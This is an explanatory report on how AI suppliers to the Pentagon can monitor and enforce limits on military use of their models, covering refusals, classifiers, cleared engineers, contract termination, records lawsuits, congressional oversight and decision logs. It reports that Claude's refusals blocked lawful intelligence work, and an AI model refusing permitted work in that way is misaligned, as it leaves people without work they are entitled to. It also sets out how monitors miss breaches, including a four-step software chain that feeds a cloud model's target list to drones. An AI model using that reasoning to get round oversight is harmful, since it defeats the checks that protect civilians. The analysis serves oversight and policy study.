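Refusal is the one technical control that still works where the company cannot see how its model is used, because it is built into the model. It could stop a user who writes openly that he wants to bomb a working hospital, but a user who asks separately about the hospital's layout, generator and busiest hours may get all three answers. The model also cannot check what users tell it, such as a claim that an officer will review every entry on a list.

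Refusals can also block lawful work. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude's refusals of lawful work on intercepts and threat assessments helped the Pentagon's case in the D.C. Circuit, and that the majority also pointed to Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model. A company that relies on refusals because it has no other control therefore risks being excluded for using them.

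The Pentagon has also pressed for models that refuse less. In February, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post described its push to get commercial models onto classified networks without many of the restrictions that ordinary users face. In two OpenAI contract documents obtained by The Intercept, the department asks the company to minimise refusals. Both parties say these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision. OpenAI says it does not provide the classified service with "guardrails off" or use models that lack safety training.

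A hidden refusal is hard to conceal if it affects common work. Before a new Claude model goes into service, cloud providers and the department test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with human and model baselines. Rare behaviour is harder to detect. A source who spoke to Axios worried about a one-in-a-million chance that a model does something unpredictable. At that rate, a test with 10,000 prompts would have about a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault, while a command that sent 100,000 prompts a day would encounter it about every ten days.

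### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or replies and flags or blocks certain kinds. The company can adjust it without retraining the model. A model's refusal usually depends on one conversation, but a classifier can look for patterns across many requests, so it might catch a user who repeatedly asks the model to steer a drone.

People have to check the requests that a classifier flags, and most of the flags can be false. Suppose that 20 of a command's 100,000 daily requests cross a line, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would raise about 1,018 flags a day, of which 18 would be correct. At ten minutes a flag, checking them would take about 170 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people, all of whom would need clearance to read the prompts. The rate of false flags would probably be higher than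 1 percent in an office where most of the work concerns strikes, because the permitted requests look a lot like the forbidden ones.

### Why the text may not show the purpose

In the earlier example of a model that describes a warehouse from forty reports, an analyst who tracks missile deliveries and an officer who wants to bomb the building could send the same request and get the same summary.

| Request about the warehouse | Possible use in an intelligence file | Possible use in a strike |
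|---|---|---|
| Summarise the forty reports | Follow missile deliveries | Support a target nomination |
| List the entrances and guard shifts | Judge how important the site is | Choose where and when to hit it |
| Compare this month's images with last month's | Watch new construction | Check that the target is still what the folder describes |
| Estimate how many people live within 200 metres | Study the neighbourhood | Estimate civilian harm |

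The last two requests might save a clinic next to the target. A strict filter that blocked them as targeting work would make the strike more dangerous for civilians without preventing it.

The text doesn't contain the facts that separate the two columns, such as which program sent the request, whether someone pasted the answer into a target folder, and what happened to the folder afterwards. The military and its integrator hold that information. They could label each request with its mission and log which decision each answer fed into, and a company or an inspector could check the log. But this depends on the customer labelling requests honestly and sharing the log.

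Any competent classifier would recognise "Rank these 200 buildings for attack" as targeting, but neither Anthropic's two exceptions nor OpenAI's published contract language forbids the request. Those texts restrict weapons that act without the necessary human control, and the request doesn't show who will read the ranking or what the weapon will do next. A classifier therefore has a better chance of detecting breaches of the companies' other main limit, on domestic surveillance, because the prompt itself may contain an American's name, address or phone number.

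### OpenAI's claim to verify its limits

OpenAI makes the strongest claim of any supplier. It says its architecture for classified work will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by "running and updating classifiers". On paper it has more control than Anthropic had:

| | Claude Gov, according to Lin's order | OpenAI's classified service, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
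| Monitoring | A program scores prompts; Anthropic cannot read the scores | OpenAI runs the classifiers |
| Changes after delivery | None; Anthropic can only offer a new model | OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring around the model |
| Reading prompts | Not possible | OpenAI does not say |
| Company staff | Respond to the department's feedback on tests | Cleared engineers work with users; cleared researchers are "in the loop" |
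| Stopping the service | Not possible once the model is in place | OpenAI could end the contract; it describes no technical cut-off |

To verify compliance with its red line on autonomous weapons, OpenAI would have to establish whether the model's output reached a weapon and whether a person chose the target. Under the contract's narrower wording, it would also have to establish whether any rule required human control of that weapon. It could not determine any of this with confidence from a classifier that reads prompts and replies. Engineers in the right headquarters might be able to determine all of it, but only for the systems the department lets them see, so the verification would not be very independent.

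The classifiers are still useful because they could detect a user who openly tells the model to pick a target and fire, and they might deter others from trying. But a month without an alert is weak evidence that no breach took place, because the most serious breaches can happen without producing any suspicious text.

In a memo to his staff, Amodei more bluntly called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to Lin's account of a press report. He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost its government business, and his own company had far fewer technical controls on classified networks. The charge also goes too far for surveillance, where a filter has more information to use.

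The February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section called "System Oversight" that might strengthen the company's claim, but the government redacted all of it before releasing the document to The Intercept. The section could give OpenAI the right to inspect logs, or give the department the right to oversee OpenAI. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the versions that cover their classified work. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has argued that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies. He was discussing surveillance, but the redaction means the public also has to rely on that trust where weapons are concerned.

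### Does cloud hosting rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI also argues that its cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. This is right for some weapons. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so a cloud model could not have guided it. Bloomberg Government pointed out that cloud hosting also makes a service easier to cut off if something goes wrong, but noted that cloud networks can run automated decision-making systems.

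The argument fails when other software carries the model's output to the weapon. A military could build such a chain in four steps:

1. Every ten minutes, a program sends new intelligence reports to the cloud model and asks for a list of missile launchers with coordinates.
2. The model returns the list in a fixed format that other software can read.
3. Planning software assigns a drone to each entry and loads the coordinates.
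4. The drone flies there, and a small vision program on board finds the vehicle and attacks it.

The language model runs only in the data centre, but nobody makes a decision between the report and the explosion. The Pentagon's directive would probably count this chain as an autonomous weapon system, because its definition depends on whether an operator has to intervene, not on where the software runs. The model chooses what the drone attacks, although OpenAI could say that it does not "power" the drone, since it does not run the motors or the camera.

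A classifier might detect the first step, since requests arriving every ten minutes in a fixed form look automated. But a harmless map that refreshes itself for analysts would produce the same pattern. The main obstacle to this chain is the department's senior review of autonomous weapons, which OpenAI does not control and the department can waive.

In a Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, a team led by Applied Intuition planned to use OpenAI's models to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, according to a document that Bloomberg reviewed. Axios reported that the models' role excludes drone control, weapon integration and target selection, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that the work fits its policies. The role does seem to be limited in this way. But if Applied Intuition or a later contractor replaced the commander's voice with sentences from another program,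 OpenAI's model would translate the same kind of text in the same way. No report suggests that anyone has done this.

### Staff, updates and termination

Security-cleared staff on site can notice things a classifier cannot detect. An engineer who helps connect a model to planning software, for example, knows where the model's output goes and can ask why no officer is involved between two steps.

OpenAI may place engineers at combatant commands to help government employees set up and use the system. Their job is to make the product work for the customer, so they are not well placed to police that customer. They will also see only the units they visit. An engineer who finds a breach could not lawfully pass the classified details to colleagues who lack clearance, so the person at OpenAI who decides whether to end the contract might hear only that something is wrong. OpenAI's cleared safety researchers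 could help with this, but the company has not published how many it has or what they are allowed to read.

Control of updates helps some suppliers more than others. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the D.C. Circuit gave weight to the possibility that Anthropic could push updates to Claude Gov. Lin's order explains that this possibility is limited because nobody can patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. On those facts, Anthropic can withhold a better model or offer a more restricted one, but the existing model keeps working either way.

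OpenAI's classifiers give it a stronger means of enforcement, because a company that runs them could in principle change what the service blocks from one day to the next. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having a similar ability, to alter a model's behaviour in the middle of an operation. The department evidently accepted OpenAI's arrangement in February, but it has a reason to reconsider after the presidential memorandum of June 2026, which directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade AI the forces depend on. OpenAI has not said whether the department must approve changes to the classifiers first.

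Termination detects nothing by itself, and a company can use it only after some other control has revealed a breach. It is also slow. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the only large example, and there it was the customer who wanted the product gone:

| Date in 2026 | State of the removal |
|---|---|
| February 27 | The president orders agencies to stop, with six months for the Pentagon |
| June | The department's technology chief says about two-thirds of the move is complete |
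| September 29 | Deadline for military offices and contractors to remove Anthropic's software |
| October | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The June figure and the deadline come from MeriTalk, and the October statement comes from MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. American forces were reportedly using Claude in the war with Iran for much of that time. A supplier that ended a contract over an unlawful strike might therefore see its model used in many more strikes before the customer finished replacing it, unless the supplier could switch the service off.

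The removal also shows how the threat to end a contract weakens as replacements become available. In February a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. By June, the technology chief said that OpenAI's and Google's models were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption. Ending a contract still frees the company from responsibility for later uses, which may be reason enough for some firms to keep the right to do so.

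### Integrators and resellers

Fortune (2026) reports that Claude reached classified networks on Palantir's software platform and Amazon's cloud. The integrators agreed to a version of Anthropic's usage policy written for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's risk memo refers to the terms of Anthropic's contract "with our Prime contractor". Anthropic therefore relied on a contractor's promise to apply its rules to the soldiers who used Claude. If a unit broke the rules, Anthropic's direct complaint would be against Palantir, which would have to confront its best customer.

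Palantir was also better placed than Anthropic to see a breach, since it built the connections between Claude, the target database and the map. It is not public how much Palantir may monitor on the Pentagon's networks or tell its suppliers. The customer can also have trouble seeing which products its contractors use. When the Pentagon set out to remove Claude, it asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, which suggests that it did not have a complete list of those that were.

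Buying through a reseller can change which rules apply. According to employees cited in a Wired report that TechRadar summarises, the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud while OpenAI still banned military use. Microsoft had a licence to sell the technology, and OpenAI's policies did not cover the Azure service in the same way. TechRadar does not report what the Pentagon did with the models, so this is not evidence that they were used in targeting.

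Anthropic has tried to close this gap by applying its policy to people who use Claude through a cloud provider. It is less clear whose terms govern the newer classified services. The Miami Herald argued in May that cloud companies only host the models and that the agreements with the model makers will determine how the Pentagon uses them. But DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight firms that had agreed to classified deployment "for lawful operational use", including the cloud hosts Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. If a host accepts that standard but the model's maker insists on narrower terms, which terms bind the user will depend on contracts that nobody outside has seen.

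### Microsoft and Project Nimbus in Israel

A supplier's ability to enforce limits depends on what it can find out and what its contract lets it do, as two cases from Israel show. In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or in government cloud systems that other companies supplied.

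In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Their sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets. Microsoft ordered a new review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told staff the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry.

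Smith said that the reviewers did not read the customer's data. They used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and the evidence he cited included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A cloud company can learn something about a customer's purpose without opening any files, because billing records show where a customer stores data and how much. But Microsoft already had those records, and acted on them only after journalists told it what to look for.

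The cut-off had limited effect. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre soon after the first article, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon.

Amazon and Google supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military, under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract they won in 2021. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported, partly from leaked finance ministry documents, that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if a use breaks their terms of service. Google has said that Israeli ministries agree to follow its terms, and that the contract is not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Both accounts could be accurate, because a customer can agree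 to rules that its supplier has no right to enforce by cutting off access. If the report is right, Google or Amazon would breach the contract by restricting access as Microsoft did for Unit 8200.

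## What outsiders can check

The public knows about the reported Nimbus terms because someone leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, and it knows part of what American AI companies signed because a news organisation sued for the contracts. Outsiders can also read court filings, question officials through Congress, or wait for an inquiry after a strike goes wrong. Most of these channels give access to contracts, budgets and policies, but very few give access to the records of how staff chose a target, which would show whether the targeting was AI-assisted or AI-directed.

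### The records lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a US agency for records and sue if the agency does not produce them. The Intercept sued with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and by September 2026 it had obtained more than 400 pages of records on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government withheld parts of the records, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

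The "System Oversight" section of the amendment that put OpenAI's models on classified networks is entirely blacked out. Even the full text would probably show only who may inspect the system, not what inspectors had found.

The government released a copy of version P00003 of OpenAI's agreement that requires the company to deliver "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and no page was marked as a draft. Biddle reports that a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation.

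A Pentagon official then suggested that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract. He promised a full account of the mistake, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the "correct document" would follow, but he could not say when.

OpenAI says the department proposed the wording, the company rejected it, and the signed agreement leaves it out. A separate page shows that both sides signed version P00003 on February 6, but a draft and a final text could carry the same number, so this does not settle the dispute. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract, which would be true even if a later version had replaced one that contained it.

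OpenAI's account is probably right, because it is specific and the government has promised to release the document that could disprove it. But even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon asked for the wording, so the papers are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

The meaning of "minimal" is less clear. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute takes it to mean few safeguards or none. It could also describe a model changed only so that it no longer refuses lawful staff work. Biddle notes that the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, so any model sold for AI-assisted targeting has to refuse less. The February 27 amendment has a section under the same heading about testing and refining the mission models, but the government redacted its text.

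A judge can make the Pentagon justify what it withholds. Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024) describes a case in which a journalist asked for records on the military's use of AI, and the Pentagon withheld 5,000 pages under an exemption for critical infrastructure. The judge found that the Pentagon had not adequately explained how the exemption applied, but denied both sides' motions, which left the Pentagon free to offer a better explanation.

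Requesters also need to know that a deal exists. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements". These fall outside the normal purchasing rules, and the government does not have to list them on its public spending site. Poulson, whose newsletter covers such contracts, says the OpenAI and Anthropic awards are among these agreements. The main public record of military AI contracts was a federal procurement database, and he reports that the Trump administration has begun to phase out anonymous access to it.

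### Court cases, leaks and company statements

Anthropic sued after a dispute with the Pentagon, and the lawsuits put emails and sworn statements on the public record. Suppliers that accept the Pentagon's terms have no reason to sue, so no comparable record exists for OpenAI, Google or xAI. Claude's role in targeting was not examined in Anthropic's cases.

The public has learned more about targeting itself from leaks. Most of what it knows about Maven's target lists in the Iran war, and about the outdated record of the school in Minab, came from unnamed people. Reporters from several outlets were covering a war in progress and a strike that killed more than 150 people. Matters that draw less attention take longer to come out. According to TechRadar, OpenAI employees did not reveal the Pentagon's early use of the company's models through Microsoft until 2026, about two years after OpenAI dropped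 its ban on military use.

Reporters now have less access to the Pentagon. Major news organisations gave up their press credentials in 2025 rather than accept new reporting rules. In November 2026 The Intercept and the Freedom of the Press Foundation sued for records of an alleged list of journalists "to disregard", according to TheWrap's *Journalism Groups Sue Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon Over Alleged ‘Media Blacklist’*. According to the complaint, a Central Command press aide told a reporter that the list existed. Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, denies it.

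Company statements add little about military use. When The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific contract language in March, a spokesperson sent links to its chief executive's earlier public statements. Anthropic reports on people who misuse its commercial service, such as the Russian drone developers, but it could not report on the Pentagon's use in the same way because it could not read the prompts there. The department was not much more open about the 2025 awards. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that when the outlet asked whether anyone had vetted the four companies' models beforehand, an official said the office was "exercising risk management practices" and declined to elaborate.

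### Congress and its auditors

Congress can go further than reporters because its defence committees receive classified briefings. It has used the annual defence act, one of the few bills it passes every year, to demand information about autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, list the main duties:

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must do | What the duty covers |
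|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Brief the committees within 30 days | Any change to Directive 3000.09 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Report every year until the end of 2029 | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Fiscal 2026 | Send an unclassified notice within 30 days, with reasons | Any waiver of the directive |
| Fiscal 2026 | Assess its major AI systems by January 2028 | Deployed systems with at least 500 users a year |

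The first duty will matter soon because the president ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026. The committees should get a briefing within 30 days of the change, even if the Pentagon delays publishing the text. But the first three duties depend on the directive, which probably does not cover headquarters software that ranks targets. Nobody needs a waiver to use such software, so Congress would receive no notice of it.

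The fourth duty covers more than weapons. Its threshold of 500 users is a weakness, because a tool used by a few targeting cells of 20 people each would fall below it. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The deadline is also a problem, because the companies will probably have replaced today's models several times by 2028.

Audits are slow too. In 2024 the Senate asked for a review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI rules, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its findings in October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Its responsible-AI division had filled three of ten authorised posts, and 29 of 64 planned tasks remained incomplete in April. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*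 (2026) reports that a council for resolving problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that four parts of the department told the auditors they had faced difficulties in that period that more collaboration could have eased.

These findings show how few people are available to check military AI, but they don't cover any strikes. GAO also notes that Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made freedom from usage limits part of the standard for responsible AI, so an office could now meet part of that standard by removing a supplier's limits.

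The Pentagon's inspector general can open files that GAO might struggle to get, but the law lets the secretary of defense stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence. Congress must be notified when this happens.

*The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that Congress cannot legally enforce its own reporting requirements and can only press a reluctant department through its control of money, hearings or impeachment. Another difficulty is the number of reports the Pentagon owes Congress, which grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told an audience that he has AI draft a yearly report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. AI drafting is not a fault in itself, but the department may have done little fact-finding for a report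 that took little effort to write.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On November 20, the president ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the White House before answering Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Those that refuse could lose their contracts, according to *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. The White House says some lawmakers have harassed private companies to get around executive privilege, the president's power to keep deliberations confidential. The order applies to companies such as OpenAI and Palantir while they hold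 federal contracts, so if a committee asks either company how the military uses its product, the White House may have helped prepare the answer.

### Inquiries after a strike

Military investigators have the best access. They can read the target folder, see who opened it and question the staff. The investigation of the Minab strike reportedly found that relying too much on AI was a cause, which no outsider had been able to establish, but its report was still secret in mid-October. A foreign or UN inquiry can examine the wreckage and satellite images and interview witnesses, but without American records it cannot determine who or what put the school on the target list.

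An inquiry also starts only after a visible disaster. If software wrongly nominates an empty warehouse as a target, nobody outside the staff is likely to notice, although the same fault could kill people the next time.

### What a year of silence is worth

A company or a commander may point out that nobody has reported a breach. How much this proves depends on how likely a breach is to become public. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that staff broke a certain limit last year, and a 5 percent chance that such a breach would become public within the year. Out of 200 such years, 100 would contain a breach, and 5 of those breaches would become public. Of the 195 years with no report, 95 would still contain a breach, so a year without a report lowers the observer's estimate only from 50 to 49 percent.

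If the chance of exposure were 80 percent, 20 of the 100 breaches would stay hidden. That would leave 120 quiet years, 17 percent of which would contain a breach. The table shows how much suspicion remains after a quiet year for observers who started with different views, assuming nobody publishes a false report.

| Chance that a breach becomes public | Starting suspicion 10% | Starting suspicion 50% | Starting suspicion 90% |
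|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 49% | 90% |
| 20% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 64% |

In the top row, people who trust the Pentagon and people who do not can both reasonably keep their opinions after a year in which no breach is exposed. If the breach continued with the same 5 percent chance of exposure every year, it would take about 31 years without exposure to lower a person's suspicion from 50 percent to 17 percent.

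Nobody has measured the chance of exposure, but it must vary a good deal. It was high in the case of the school in Minab. It is probably very low when an officer approves a long list without reading it, because the few people who know are bound by secrecy and may not think that anything went wrong. Approving a model's ranked list in bulk also does not break the published terms of Anthropic or OpenAI, so an absence of reported breaches would be no evidence of how often this form of AI-directed targeting happens.

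### Logs, tests and strike reports

The most direct remedy is to record each decision so that auditors with security clearances can review it later. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would require autonomous weapons and other military AI to keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" for review after an attack. For a ranked list of buildings, such a log could include the question staff asked the model, the reports the model used, its answer, the documents the officer opened, and the time between opening them and giving approval. The log would supply most of the facts needed to apply the real-choice test.

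An auditor would need to read only a sample of the entries. If officers approved 5 percent of the entries on a long list without opening the evidence, an auditor who checked 59 entries at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such approval. At ten minutes an entry, the check would take about ten hours.

The military could object that such a log would put its sources, targets and methods in one place and attract foreign spies, but staff already store most of this material in target folders. Auditors could limit further exposure by reading the log on the military's own computers and publishing only totals, such as the share of nominations that officers rejected. Someone might also alter the log after a bad strike. To help detect this, software can compute a short code from each entry and the code before it, so that changing one entry changes every later code. An auditor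 elsewhere could keep the codes to check for changes without seeing any targets.

Kelly's bill has a loophole here, because its design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 also includes records of target selection data and logic. Its summary does not mention operators' actions. If the committee left those out, the log could show why the software ranked a building first but not whether anybody looked at the evidence.

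Independent testing before use would show how often a system is wrong and under what conditions. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that an outside assessment of suppliers' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI office, wanted the companies to share their own results and the government to be able to run its own tests. Anthropic said it does not share its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Testers could measure errors without them by giving the system realistic tasks, including target folders with known mistakes.

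An enemy would learn from published results where the system fails. Kelly's bill deals with this by requiring the Pentagon's operational testing office to publish its standards but not a weapon's results. A more common objection is delay. Hegseth wrote in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That is reasonable for some office software, but the argument is weaker for a tool that proposes where to drop bombs, because a fault in it can affect every unit that uses it.

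The bill would require certification only for weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision, so a program that ranks targets for an officer would not need it. The testing office may also be too small for the job. The Pentagon cut the office's size by half in 2025, according to Khlaaf, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

A third remedy would be a mandatory report on AI's part in each strike that harms civilians. Investigators would have to say who or what first proposed the target, whether the software showed a warning and, if so, whether staff set it aside, and what the reviewers changed. Asking only whether AI was involved would be useless, because Maven contributes to so much of the work that the answer would nearly always be yes. For Minab, such a report might have shown within weeks whether officers had expected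 a warning that Maven was not set up to give.

Central Command credited Maven's algorithms with helping to identify targets in the strikes of February 2024, so it does not treat every fact about how it finds targets as secret. Officials could still object that such reports would teach an enemy how American forces find targets. To reduce that risk, the reports could omit the sensors involved and appear some months later, with the full version going to the committees.

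### The 2026 defence bills

Both chambers' versions of the fiscal 2027 defence bill include parts of these ideas. The Senate committee's text would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's bill describes one in more detail, modelled on civil aviation's confidential reporting systems. Staff would have to report cases in which an AI system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. These reports would begin to provide a count of bad nominations that people caught, which the exercises and field reports lack. They would not include bad nominations that nobody noticed. The findings would go to Congress in classified briefings twice a year.

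The House text is broader. It would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and matching weapons to targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would nearly close the gap in Directive 3000.09, and of all the 2026 clauses it best fits how staff use language models. But guidelines are internal rules, and the department could write weak ones without telling the public much.

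The House narrowly passed its bill in July. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill that month in protest at the war with Iran, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Either clause could be dropped before the bill becomes law.

### Who should judge

Khlaaf objects to giving the companies this job at all, telling Biddle that decisions about targeting recommendations and guardrails in war are "ultimately state obligations". The Pentagon makes a similar argument about democratic authority when it rejects suppliers' limits, but it concludes that the department should decide, while Khlaaf wants independent assessment.

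The opposite view is that nobody outside the AI companies knows enough. The 2025 contracts describe the companies as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming next. Anthropic defended its two limits in a similar way. The Pentagon's weak oversight supports this view, since three people in a responsible-AI division cannot evaluate 378 uses of AI.

The companies know how their models fail but not what officers did with the answers. The military does know, but it has an interest in the verdict, so neither should be the only judge. Cleared auditors who answer to Congress could examine the companies' test results and the military's logs. They would not need to match the companies' expertise to find out whether an officer had opened a folder. GAO would be a sensible place for such a team, though a two-year audit would be too slow for software that changes every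 few months. The November order could also be an obstacle, because a company would have to consult the White House before answering Congress's questions about its test results.
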